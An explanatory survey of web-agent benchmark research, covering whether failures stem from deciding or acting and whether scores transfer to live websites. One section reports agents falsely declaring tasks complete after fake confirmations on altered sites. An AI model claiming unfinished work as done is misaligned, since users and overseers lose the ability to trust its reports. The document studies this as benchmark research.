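If an agent's success rate is $d \times a$, where $d$ is how often it decides correctly and $a$ is how often it acts correctly, then perfect acting would raise the rate to $d$ and perfect deciding would raise it to $a$. An agent with $d = 0.6$ and $a = 0.9$ succeeds 54% of the time. Perfect acting would bring it to 60% and perfect deciding to 90%, so deciding is the bigger problem. But a small gain from perfecting one part doesn't prove that the part was already good. If $d = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, perfect acting only raises success from 5% to 10%, although the agent acts wrongly in half of its episodes.

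### Perfect choices in WebShop

Yao and colleagues tested search queries from four sources on the 500 test instructions. They replaced everything after the search with their choice oracle, the program that has access to the reward and tries every product and option in the results. The oracle takes hundreds or thousands of steps per episode.

| Source of the query | Success with ordinary choices | Success with the oracle |
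|---|---|---|
| The instruction, pasted in | 9.6% (fixed rule) | 85.4% |
| The trained agent's query model | 29.1% | 84.2% |
| Human experts' first query | – | 85.6% |
| Human experts' last query | 59.6% | 87.8% |

An oracle that made perfect choices added 76 points to the fixed rule and 28 points to the experts. The query mattered much less. With the oracle choosing, the experts' last queries were only 2.4 points better than pasting in the instruction, and the trained model's queries were slightly worse than pasting it in. The shop's software does the clicking in WebShop, so almost none of these gains can have come from better acting, and the bottleneck was choosing products and options.

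But the oracle also had the hidden attribute list, so it could find products whose wording the scoring program accepts, and it had no step limit. Part of the experts' 28-point gap therefore comes from strict scoring and limited patience, as well as bad choices.

The opposite experiment, with a perfect searcher, is harder to design. Yao and colleagues point out that the obvious method, searching for the target product's name, would almost always put that product first in the results. This would make the choice trivial too, so the experiment would not isolate the effect of search.

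Recent failures in WebShop fit the same pattern. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), which tested a way for agents to build up written knowledge about a task, classified 62 failed episodes. In half of them, the agent found broadly the right product but chose the wrong size, colour or quantity. Another 27% ran out of steps, and in 15% the agent bought from the wrong category. Acting can still cause a failure, though. In one episode, the shop rejected the agent's attempt to press Buy Now as invalid, and the agent repeated it until its 15 steps ran out.

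### A person to do the clicking

On ordinary websites, an agent also has to find the right element on the page. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested how much this requirement lowers performance. Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. Given a screenshot, the model described the next step in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A separate stage then matched the description to an element.

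They compared three automatic matching methods with a person who clicked whatever the model had described. The table shows the share of individual steps that were correct on three Mind2Web test sets of 30 tasks each.

| How the description became an action | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave the element's text and type, and a program searched the page | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
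| The model picked a numbered box drawn on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| The model picked from a list of elements in text form | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person found the element | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

The numbered boxes worked badly because GPT-4V misread them. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the model described the right step but picked the wrong element. In 54% of them, it made up a box or label, and in the rest it found the element but matched it to the wrong label.

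Zheng and colleagues also ran SeeAct on 90 tasks on live websites. It completed 37.8% with the text list and 51.1% when a person did the matching, a difference of 12 tasks. The gap was wider on tasks that needed more actions. The results support their conclusion that grounding was still a major challenge.

But SeeAct probably lost more tasks to bad decisions than to bad actions. In the simple model, $d$ is 0.511, the success rate with perfect matching, so $a$ is $0.378 / 0.511 \approx 0.74$. Perfect acting raised success by 13 points, while perfect decisions would have raised it by about 36 points, to 74%. On individual steps, the two kinds of error were more evenly balanced. On new tasks, for example, the model's description was right 61.9% of the time, and about 63% of the right descriptions led to the right action when matched using the text list.

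The step scores understate how good SeeAct's decisions were, because a step counted as correct only if it matched a human demonstrator's, and most tasks can be done well in several ways. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SeeAct with human help passed only 13.3% of tasks when every step had to match, but 51.1% on live sites.

### A person to do the planning

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, replaced the planning instead. They divided an agent into a planner, which lists subgoals, and an executor, which turns each subgoal into browser actions. Their 104 tasks on live websites came from Mind2Web-Live, in which experts had marked the points an agent needs to pass through. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, turned these marks into written plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. The plans averaged three subgoals.

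With these human plans, GPT-5 nano completed all the subgoals in 38.5% of tasks and succeeded on 36.4%. If the subgoals were equally hard and independent, it would have completed each one about 73% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%.

GPT-5 nano's own plans did worse than the human ones when it wrote them in ordinary language, but nearly as well when it wrote them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that gives each step conditions and effects. Since a better plan helped so little, Aghzal and colleagues concluded that execution was the main bottleneck.

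The executor made different mistakes depending on the format of its actions.

| Action format | Invalid actions |
|---|---|
| The model writes out the whole action, including the target element | 34.0% |
| The model picks from a numbered list of valid actions | 2.0% |
| The model has a wider set of actions, including web searches and going to an address | 3.0% |

A low rate of invalid actions didn't mean that the model could decide what to do. When it was uncertain, in the first format it wrote actions for elements that didn't exist, in the second it picked arbitrarily from the list, and in the third it resorted to searches and guessed addresses. About 32% of its jumps to an address led to pages that didn't exist, and 16.7% of its actions were outside the website it was supposed to use.

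The 36.4% success rate comes from the wider set of actions, so invalid actions can't explain most of the failures. A bigger problem was that 34.2% of all actions left the page unchanged. Some may have been harmless, because the agent could also save notes or give a final answer, but many were failed attempts that it repeated.

One episode shows that deciding and acting can be hard to separate. An agent was asked to find deals for the Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park. It searched Google and opened a result for a different Six Flags park. It then went to a page for choosing a park and tried three times to select the Great Escape from a menu. Each attempt failed. The agent clicked the menu between attempts but never tried another route. Aghzal and colleagues count all of this as low-level execution, but opening the wrong park's page and trying the same method three times were both poor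 choices.

Aghzal and colleagues also let the agent revise its plan once after a failure, continuing from the last successful subgoal or starting again. Replanning substantially improved subgoal completion and overall success for GPT-5 nano, but did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The revised plans were less like the human ones; with PDDL, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. So the gain probably came from what the agent had learned about the site, and perhaps also from the extra attempt.

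The experiment is limited to three small models that saw only text descriptions of pages, not screenshots. GPT-5 nano also judged the results, and people who checked its verdicts agreed with 43 of 50 on final results and 41 of 50 on individual subgoals. Errors in the subgoal verdicts matter more than they would in an ordinary test, because those verdicts determined whether the agent moved on or tried again. If the errors were independent, the judge would have assessed all three subgoals of an average plan correctly only about 55% of the time ($0.82^3$). Some of the failures blamed on execution may therefore have been caused by the judge's errors.

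### The same click, alone and in a shop

Another way to separate the two faults is to test the same interaction by itself and inside a longer task. Li and Waldo did this in *WebSuite*. They built a website whose buttons, links and forms record every interaction, then ran SeeAct and natbot, a simple text-based agent from 2022, on single interactions and on two shopping tasks. One task was to order a laptop and fill in the delivery address, and the other was to add a laptop with the most expensive options to the cart.

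| Agent and interaction | Alone | In the shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, clicking a link | 3 of 8 | 0 of 13 |
| SeeAct, clicking an icon | 7 of 8 | 13 of 16 |
| SeeAct, typing in a text field | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 |
| natbot, clicking a link | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 |
| natbot, filling in a basic form | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| natbot, filling in a complex form | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

SeeAct failed all 16 runs of the two shopping tasks. In three, it never got past the search. In the other 13, it reached the search results but couldn't open a product, because it tried to click the larger container around the link instead of the link. This was a fault in acting that a page with a single link might not reveal.

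Li and Waldo describe SeeAct's performance on links alone as high, but it succeeded in only 3 of 8 runs. If its true success rate were the same alone and inside the shop, a difference this large would still occur about 4% of the time. The 13 failures inside the shop also came from repeated runs of two tasks, so they are more like two observations than 13. Context didn't always hurt performance, since natbot did much better on basic forms inside the shop than alone, perhaps because the forms differed.

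Single interactions can also fail because of a bad decision. When Li and Waldo asked natbot to filter a table for orders from the USA, it operated the filter but applied it to customers' names instead of their countries.

### Looking for the first wrong step

Substitution experiments require a person or program to replace part of the agent. Reading the records of failed episodes takes less work, and researchers can do it for any agent. But a failure often becomes visible long after its cause, so they need a rule for assigning blame.

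In *CUADebug* (2026), the person or program diagnosing a failed episode starts at the end and works backwards to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. In one example, an agent had to turn the slide numbers in a presentation red. Early on, it meant to select the text but selected the frame around it, and many steps later the number was still grey. A diagnosis based on the last few steps would have blamed the formatting.

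People applied this rule to 184 failed episodes from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. In 110 cases (60%), the first mistake was in reasoning and control, such as ignoring a requirement or misjudging progress. In 36 cases (20%), the agent misread the screen, and in 25 (14%), it knew what to do but used the wrong target or gesture. In the other 13, the fault was in the environment or tools.

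Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. The agent wasn't at fault in 23 of them, because the benchmark's checker had rejected a good answer (16 cases) or the task was broken (seven). Of the 122 failures that were clearly the agent's, 35.2% began with planning, 13.9% with execution or grounding, and 39.3% with checking, which includes failing to notice that an action had no effect. The rest didn't fit these groups or were too ambiguous to classify.

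Most of the difference between these results and *CUADebug*'s comes from the categories. *CUADebug* counts misjudged progress as a reasoning fault, while Dong and colleagues put it under checking. Acting accounts for about 14% in both, but the match is partly a coincidence, because Dong and colleagues' acting group also includes lost context and badly formed commands, and their scheme has no separate category for misread screens.

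Repeated actions are the hardest to classify. In one failure from WorkArena, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Dong and colleagues treat repetition as a checking fault if the agent had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action had no effect. Such cases make up 29.5% of the failures. Aghzal and colleagues classify actions that change nothing as execution faults. If Dong and colleagues did the same, execution would become their largest group, at 43% of failures.

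Even people who use the same rules often disagree. Dong and colleagues found that agreement between two language models was 0.71 on whether a failure was genuine but only 0.41 on its cause, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The categories used to label failures can also determine the answer in advance. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, used a language model to label failures from more than 3,100 episodes of web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. They report that planning and memory faults come to dominate as tasks get longer. But none of their seven categories is for clicking the wrong element. They classify their example of a failed click that the agent keeps repeating under accumulated errors, so their results don't show how many failures began with poor acting.

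*SaaS-Bench* and *EgoUseBench* illustrate how hard it can be to tell whether an agent failed in deciding or in acting. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional work in real business software. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to create a required record more often than it created one with a wrong value. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to planning and navigation, but a record can also be missing because the agent couldn't operate the form. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents requests tied to first-person video. In its ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of failures come under "context grounding", where the agent fails to match the user's description to the right item on a website. In WebShop, that would be a fault of deciding.

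*CUADebug* also tests whether a diagnosis is useful. It replays failed episodes to a fixed point and lets the agent continue with the same number of steps. Agents that saw only the history of the failed attempt completed 13.9% of the tasks. Agents that also received an automatic diagnosis and a suggested correction completed 28.5%, or 29.9% with the full method.

The diagnoses helped even though they were often not exactly right. On the largest group of episodes, the best automatic method identified both the exact step and the exact type of mistake in only 19.6% of cases. Some of the benefit may have come from the summary of what had already failed, or from a hint that was roughly right, so an improvement after a diagnosis is weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

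### Stronger models often stop too early

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 519 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair have the same instruction and checker, but in one the website malfunctions in a way that a competent user could work around. For example, a page might display "Saved" without saving anything. Agents ran on either page text or screenshots. The table shows how the three models tested with both types of input failed on the altered sites.

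| Model and observation | Passed, normal site | Passed, altered site | Declared the task finished when it wasn't | Got stuck acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, page text | 72.1% | 44.5% | 70.8% of failures | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28.1% | 13.1% | 28.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4, page text | 61.3% | 35.1% | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 10.2% | 5.6% | 66.2% | 33.2% |
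| Claude Opus 4.7, page text | 54.5% | 31.6% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 33.7% | 15.8% | 36.6% | 62.6% |

Except for GPT-5.4, the models failed in different ways depending on whether they saw page text or screenshots. With page text, the models could usually operate the site but stopped before finishing the task. With screenshots, Gemini and Claude mostly repeated actions that made no progress. Most of GPT-5.4's failures ended with a false claim of completion in both formats.

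In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It rightly decided to submit the return and clicked correctly, but then received a fake confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. The division into deciding and acting leaves out missing checks like this one, which are an important source of failure.

Yin and colleagues calculated these percentages without 432 failed episodes, most of which ended without any claim of completion. The six agents that used page text account for 250 of them, and including these would lower false claims of completion from 75% to about 66% of those agents' failures. The altered sites also affect the mix of failures, since fake confirmations alone accounted for 16% of these agents' test runs. The categories describe how an episode ended, but it may have first gone wrong earlier.

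In *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, six of eight models often reached the final confirmation step but didn't submit it. They may have run out of steps or time, or held back from an action they couldn't undo. We can't tell which from the records of where they stopped.

### Why the studies disagree

Yao and colleagues attribute failure to choosing, Zheng and colleagues to grounding, and Aghzal and colleagues to execution. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because each group drew the line between deciding and acting in a different place.

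Suppose an agent opens the wrong product from a list of search results. Yao and colleagues' oracle would correct this mistake, so it would count as a fault in choosing. In SeeAct's experiment, the person would click whichever product the model had described, so the mistake would count as a fault in the model's decision. Aghzal and colleagues' human plan might describe this step only as "select a suitable product", in which case opening the wrong one would count as a fault in execution.

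The action level also affects whether failures look like faults of deciding or of acting. In WebShop, the environment handles the clicking, so the agent's failures are almost all faults of deciding or checking. When an agent has to operate the page itself, its success depends heavily on the kind of interaction. In Guan and colleagues' tests of single components, agents passed 91.6% of menu and navigation tasks but only 47.7% of dragging tasks. Acting will therefore look like the main problem in a benchmark with a lot of dragging, but not in one with ordinary shops.

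The answer also depends on the model. GPT-4V often described the right step but couldn't find the element on the page. Newer models that read page text seldom have this problem, so more of their failures come from choosing badly or stopping too soon. They still have trouble acting from screenshots. Improving one part of an agent can also change how much another part matters. Pham-Dinh and colleagues' planner helped much more after they had trained the lower-level agent on single steps.

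### An experiment that could settle it

A conclusive experiment would run the same tasks with a person taking over the agent's deciding, its acting, both, or neither. To replace deciding, the person would name the next step in words ("open the second result"). To replace acting, the person would carry out the step the agent named. This keeps the line between deciding and acting in the same place throughout. SeeAct's live test provides two of the four results, and the simple model predicts the others.

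| | The model carries out each step | A person carries out each step |
|---|---|---|
| **The model decides each step** | 37.8% (measured) | 51.1% (measured) |
| **A person decides each step** | 74% (predicted) | 100% (predicted) |

If the bottom-left result were close to 74%, deciding and acting would be largely separate problems. If it were much lower, the model might find it harder to carry out steps it hadn't chosen. If the bottom-right result were well below 100%, the tasks or the checker would be at fault, as Dong and colleagues found in 15.3% of the recorded failures they audited.

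The model, page format, permitted actions, step limit and checker would have to stay the same in all four conditions. The websites should be copies that researchers can reset, because a live site might change between runs. The agent's history also needs care, because a substituted action can contradict the agent's earlier reasoning. *Repairs for Whom?*, which substitutes actions in failed episodes, avoids this by leaving the agent's earlier thoughts out of the prompt.

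A full version would add a third substitute, a person who tells the agent whether its last step worked and whether the task is finished, making eight conditions in total. To reliably detect a gap as large as SeeAct's 13 points, researchers would need about 220 tasks per condition if each condition used different tasks, and fewer if all of them used the same ones. They would also have to run the experiment separately with screenshots and with page text, since Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the answer would differ.

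## Does success on one kind of test carry over to the other, and to real websites?

Success can carry over in two ways. An agent's score on one test may predict its score on another because both depend on the same underlying model, or training on one test may make the agent better at another. Either can happen without the other, so they need different experiments.

### Do the tests rank agents in the same order?

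In 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran six models on several benchmarks using the same harness. The table shows success rates on four of them.

| Model | MiniWoB | WebArena | WorkArena level 1 | WorkArena level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 36.2% | 56.4% | 39.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.8% | 28.6% | 56.7% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6% | 24.0% | 43.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 31.4% | 45.5% | 8.5% |
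| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.6% | 18.4% | 27.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.6% | 17.4% | 27.0% | 1.3% |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 13.2 | 18.8 | 29.7 | 37.8 |

Six models rank in mostly the same order on MiniWoB as on WebArena and WorkArena. Of the 15 pairs of models, 13 are in the same order on MiniWoB as on WebArena, 13 as on WorkArena level 1, and 14 as on WorkArena level 2. Four of the five exceptions involve GPT-4o, which did better on the longer tasks than its MiniWoB score would suggest.

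But MiniWoB is a poor guide to the size of the differences between models. Claude led o1-mini by 24 points on WorkArena level 2, but the two were only two points apart on MiniWoB, which could easily be chance. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that Claude's lead came from training specifically for computer use.

Tests that are too hard are no better at telling agents apart. On WorkArena level 3, no model scored above 0.4%. On AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the open web, scores ranged from 2.1% to 6.9%, with standard errors of up to 2.4 points, so most of that ranking could be noise.

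Lù and Reddy used the same software with newer models in 2026. VisualWebArena, in the last column, is a version of WebArena whose tasks depend on images.

| Model | MiniWoB | WebArena | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7% | 51.2% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.1% | 42.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.9% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 31.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.1% | 24.1% | 24.7% |
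| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% | 3.1% | 5.3% |

MiniWoB and WebArena rank these six models identically, but this is limited evidence that success carries over, because the models differ so much in size that almost any test would get most of the order right. The two Gemini models, a harder case, are 0.6 points apart on MiniWoB, 8.9 on WebArena and 20.5 on WorkArena level 2.

Scores bunch together when most of a test's tasks are either easy for every agent or out of reach for all. If every agent passes 55% of the tasks and no agent passes another 25%, two agents' scores can differ by at most 20 points. This may be happening on MiniWoB in BrowserGym even though no agent scores close to 100%, because the step limit makes some tasks impossible or nearly impossible.

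### The same models on MiniWoB++ and WebShop

BrowserGym doesn't include WebShop, but two other studies tested the same models on both families. In one, Furuta and colleagues' model, WebGUM, scored 94.2% on MiniWoB++ and 45.0% on WebShop, while WebN-T5, an earlier model of similar design, scored 48.4% and 29.8%. WebGUM led on both tests, but its lead shrank from 46 percentage points on MiniWoB++ to 15 on WebShop.

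The other study, *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found almost no relationship. It tested three models on MiniWoB++, WebShop and Mind2Web. Its Mind2Web test uses recorded pages, and the agent has to get every step right. The table gives the results without memory of earlier tasks, using ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

| Model | MiniWoB++ | WebShop | Mind2Web |
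|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 93.8% | 27% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.7% | 31% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 27% | 2.4% |

DeepSeek scored 67 points higher than GPT-4o mini on MiniWoB++, but the two were level on WebShop. The WebShop test used only 100 tasks, so it could have missed a real difference of several points, but not one close to 67. On Mind2Web, each model passed six of 252 tasks.

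Qiu and colleagues' harness probably caused GPT-4o mini's low MiniWoB++ score. It required the model to write calls to Python functions and to identify elements by XPath, a notation for an element's place in the page. The same model scored 56.6% in BrowserGym. When Qiu and colleagues added memory methods that gave the model past examples or advice drawn from them, its MiniWoB++ score rose to between 75.0% and 97.9%, but its WebShop score rose only from 27% to between 32% and 37%. Examples can quickly fix badly formatted actions, but they help much less when an agent chooses the wrong product.

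### Does training on short tasks help with longer ones?

Furuta and colleagues tested this with WebGUM. They took the version trained on 401,000 MiniWoB++ episodes, trained it further on Mind2Web's human demonstrations, and compared it with MindAct, which also started from the language model Flan-T5 and trained on Mind2Web, but not on MiniWoB++.

| Mind2Web test set | Steps correct, MindAct | Steps correct, WebGUM | Whole tasks, MindAct | Whole tasks, WebGUM |
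|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 52.0% | 53.7% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| New websites | 38.9% | 41.6% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| New subject areas | 39.6% | 41.4% | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Furuta and colleagues call this strong positive transfer. The gains are consistent, but two or three points on individual steps is a small improvement from 401,000 episodes. The comparison also lacks a WebGUM model trained only on Mind2Web, so some of the gain may come from other differences between the two training set-ups.

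An agent trained on MiniWoB++ can also come to depend on how its pages are written. Furuta and colleagues altered the pages at test time, without changing the tasks, by adding irrelevant code at the top or bottom or by attaching screen coordinates to every element. With the coordinates added, WebN-T5's score fell from 48.4% to 6.4%, and WebGUM scored 62.6%, far below its best of 94.2%. Real pages are full of irrelevant code, so this weakness would matter much more on them.

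When Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a 2026 model on single base tasks, its scores on WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web fell unless a planner directed it.

### Does training on longer tasks help with short ones?

Lù and Reddy used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's output. Gemini 3 Pro explored WebArena's six sites in the role of 250 invented users, wrote 3,000 tasks, attempted them, and judged which attempts had succeeded. Lù and Reddy then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 2,322 successful attempts, which averaged seven steps. The training data included no tasks from MiniWoB or WorkArena.

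The last column of the table is the gain divided by the model's original failure rate. This makes comparisons between easy and hard tests fairer, because a model that already passes 63% of tasks has less room to improve than one that passes 2%.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (same sites, new tasks) | 31.0% | 41.5% | 15% |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5% | 33.9% | 8% |
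| WorkArena level 1 | 33.3% | 51.5% | 27% |
| WorkArena level 2 | 2.2% | 9.7% | 8% |
| MiniWoB | 63.2% | 69.0% | 16% |

The model gained only 5.8 points on MiniWoB, but its failures there fell by about the same share as on WebArena itself. The biggest improvement was on WorkArena level 1, whose business software looks nothing like WebArena's sites. Lù and Reddy attribute this to the model learning general skills, such as filling in forms and reading tables, that recur on many sites.

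Some of the improvement may have come from learning the test harness, BrowserGym, because the model practised its format in training and all five benchmarks ran through it. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, rose from 11.8% to 38.6% on MiniWoB but only from 3.1% to 9.2% on WebArena, as we'd expect if it had mostly learned to produce valid actions. A test in a different harness would help settle the question.

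The 9-billion-parameter model learned more than a format, though. When Lù and Reddy removed Gemini's written reasoning from the training data and kept the actions, the model reached 33.6% on WebArena, only 2.6 points above its starting score. Most of its gain on WebArena depended on the written reasoning.

Training on longer tasks has helped with short tasks more than training on short tasks has helped with longer ones. This is probably because a longer task includes short interactions and requires the agent to decide when to use them, while a task that names the button to click requires almost no decisions. But no study here tested transfer in both directions with the same model and the same amount of training data, so it is uncertain how large the difference is.

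### Can an agent reuse experience without further training?

Qiu and colleagues tested a form of transfer that doesn't change the model. Their system, LifeMem, stores past episodes, groups those with similar workflows, and writes general advice for each group. When a new task arrives, the agent receives similar episodes from the same environment and the advice for their groups.

They added experience from one environment after another, with Mind2Web immediately after MiniWoB++, so they could see whether experience from real websites affected MiniWoB++ scores. They tried three models with four memory methods, including LifeMem. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the MiniWoB++ score changed by at most about two tasks out of 48. Qwen3-32B with LifeMem gained four.

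Memory sometimes lowered scores. DeepSeek scored 93.8% on MiniWoB++ without memory and between 62.5% and 64.6% with each of the four memory methods. The methods store different things but gave nearly the same result, so the cause is more likely something they share, such as the extra material in the prompt. A model that can already do a task may do worse when it has to follow examples from another source.

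On Mind2Web, memory raised the number of tasks passed from 6 to between 8 and 11 out of 252. But by then the memory contained experience from Mind2Web's own training tasks, so we can't attribute the gain to MiniWoB++.

### From WebShop to Amazon and eBay

WebShop's developers tried their 2022 agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites without further training. They used 100 of the test instructions and scored the purchases by hand with WebShop's formula. The table shows success rates.

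| | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Trained on human episodes | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People (all participants) | 50.0% | 65% | 40% |

The trained agents did almost as well on Amazon as in WebShop and somewhat worse on eBay. With 100 instructions, the standard error is about four points, so the drop on Amazon and the gap between the two trained agents could both be due to chance.

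The agents, however, used Amazon and eBay through a script instead of operating the pages themselves. At each step, the script downloaded the real page, extracted details such as the title, price and options, and rewrote them as a WebShop page. When the agent chose an action, the script converted it into a web address to load. Choosing an option and pressing Buy happened only inside the script, so no agent bought anything. The trial is therefore evidence that the agents' searching and choosing carried over to products and search engines they hadn't trained on, but it didn't test clicking, scrolling or checking out on a live site.

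Results also depended on the shop. The fixed rule, which buys the first search result, succeeded twice as often on Amazon as in WebShop, probably because Amazon's search engine is better. eBay doesn't sell some of the products in WebShop, such as food, and its search sometimes returned nothing for long queries. People's success rate was 25 percentage points lower on eBay than on Amazon. People took 815 seconds per Amazon task, compared with under 8 for the agents.

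The models that now reach about 80% on WebShop trained for thousands of episodes on WebShop's own search engine and scoring program. Their learned behavior may suit Amazon less well than that of the 2022 agents, so their performance might drop more in a trial like this one.

### Scores on live websites

Tests on live sites don't need a converted page. The best-known is Online-Mind2Web, and published scores on it vary widely. In April 2026, the highest score on Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that collects published results, was 97.0%, for Browser Use Cloud. The highest on Princeton University's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, is 42.3%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness.

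Part of the gap comes from age, since Princeton has paused its updates and the newest model it tested dates from August 2025. The harness also matters. Princeton tested several models in both SeeAct and Browser-Use.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |

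GPT-5 and o3 did better in the SeeAct harness than in Browser-Use, while GPT-4.1 and the Claude models did better in Browser-Use. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by about six points in SeeAct and lost to it by eight in Browser-Use. Each score comes from a single run and has a standard error of nearly three points, but chance is unlikely to explain differences of ten points.

Live sites change, so a program usually can't check the result against a stored answer, and a person or a language model has to decide whether the agent succeeded. *FocusMem* (2026), which tested a memory method for agents that use screenshots, describes how the official judge, WebJudge, does this. A model lists the key points of the task, rates every screenshot for relevance, then gives a verdict based on the key points, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. It doesn't read the agent's final answer, so an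 agent that found the right page but reported the wrong price could still pass.

WebJudge can also be stricter than people. Steel.dev lists Yutori's Navigator agent at 78.7% when people judged it and 64.7% with WebJudge. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0% with people and 57.3% with WebJudge. If both of Navigator's scores come from the same episodes, the 14-point gap means the judge disagreed with people on at least 14% of them. That fits *WebRetriever* (2026), a benchmark that found WebJudge agreed with people about 85% to 87% of the time, depending on the model behind it. WebRetriever's own judge, which also inspects the requests that pages send to their servers, agreed with people 97% of the time.

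Researchers also remove tasks that no longer work. WebVoyager, an older test on 15 popular sites, began with 643 tasks. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains web agents by reinforcement learning, kept 588 of them and notes that another group used 595. An agent that passed 80% of the 588 would score 73% on the original list if it failed all 55 removed tasks. Removing impossible tasks is sensible, but scores from different lists aren't directly comparable.

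Two papers describe their methods in more detail. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) revised WebVoyager's tasks and set rules for issues such as website failures and human marking. Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded on 68.6% of tasks. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on live sites to train a model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, 64.0% on DeepShop and 74.1% on WebVoyager in their own harness, which gives the model a screenshot and a short text description of what its last action changed. They had removed training tasks that overlapped with these tests.

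Stronger models do better on some live tests. Browser Use, which makes the harness of the same name, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 80 of its 100 browser tasks. Of the 20 failures, four hit a 30-minute time limit and the other 16 gave wrong results. The company tested the model in its own product on its own benchmark, so the score is best read as what a well-matched harness can achieve.

High scores on one live test don't guarantee high scores on another. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* describes ClawBench as 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms. The best score listed is 33.3%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Few systems have been tested on ClawBench, so newer ones might do much better.

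Scores on a live test also depend on task difficulty. Steel.dev lists an early Claude computer-use agent at 29.0% overall on Online-Mind2Web, with 56.6% on easy tasks, 20.3% on medium ones and 14.9% on hard ones. The overall average doesn't show this drop, which is much like the one between MiniWoB and longer benchmarks.

### Obstacles that neither family contains

Some failures on live sites have little to do with clicking or planning. Yang and colleagues list pop-ups, redirects, bot detection, blocking and network failures among the problems their software had to handle. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues explain that sites detect robots by using CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy only for people), limiting requests from one internet address, and analyzing visitors' behavior. A site may also show different languages, times or advertisements depending on the browser's location, so two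 runs of the same task may not start from the same page.

MiniWoB imitates a few of the obstacles found on real websites. One task is to close a dialog box, and another is to log in while a pop-up gets in the way. But its login tasks supply the username and password and don't check whether the visitor is human. A real site may send a code to the user's phone, which the agent can't read without access to the phone. WebShop has no accounts or pop-ups, and its pages always load.

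Better clicking won't get an agent past a site that has blocked its address. Yang and colleagues' harness retries pages that fail to load and records whether the site or the model caused a failure. It also shows the model what each action changed, so the model can detect clicks that did nothing. These measures reduce the effect of ordinary faults, but they don't prevent a site from blocking robots.

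Researchers have to decide how to count tasks that a website blocks the agent from completing. Suppose sites block an agent on 30 of 300 tasks and it completes 200 of the other 270. Its success rate is 66.7% if the blocked tasks count as failures and 74.1% if they are excluded. A person who wants the agent to do their shopping should care about the lower figure, because they have to make any blocked purchases themselves. A researcher comparing two models may prefer the higher figure if both models were blocked on the same tasks.
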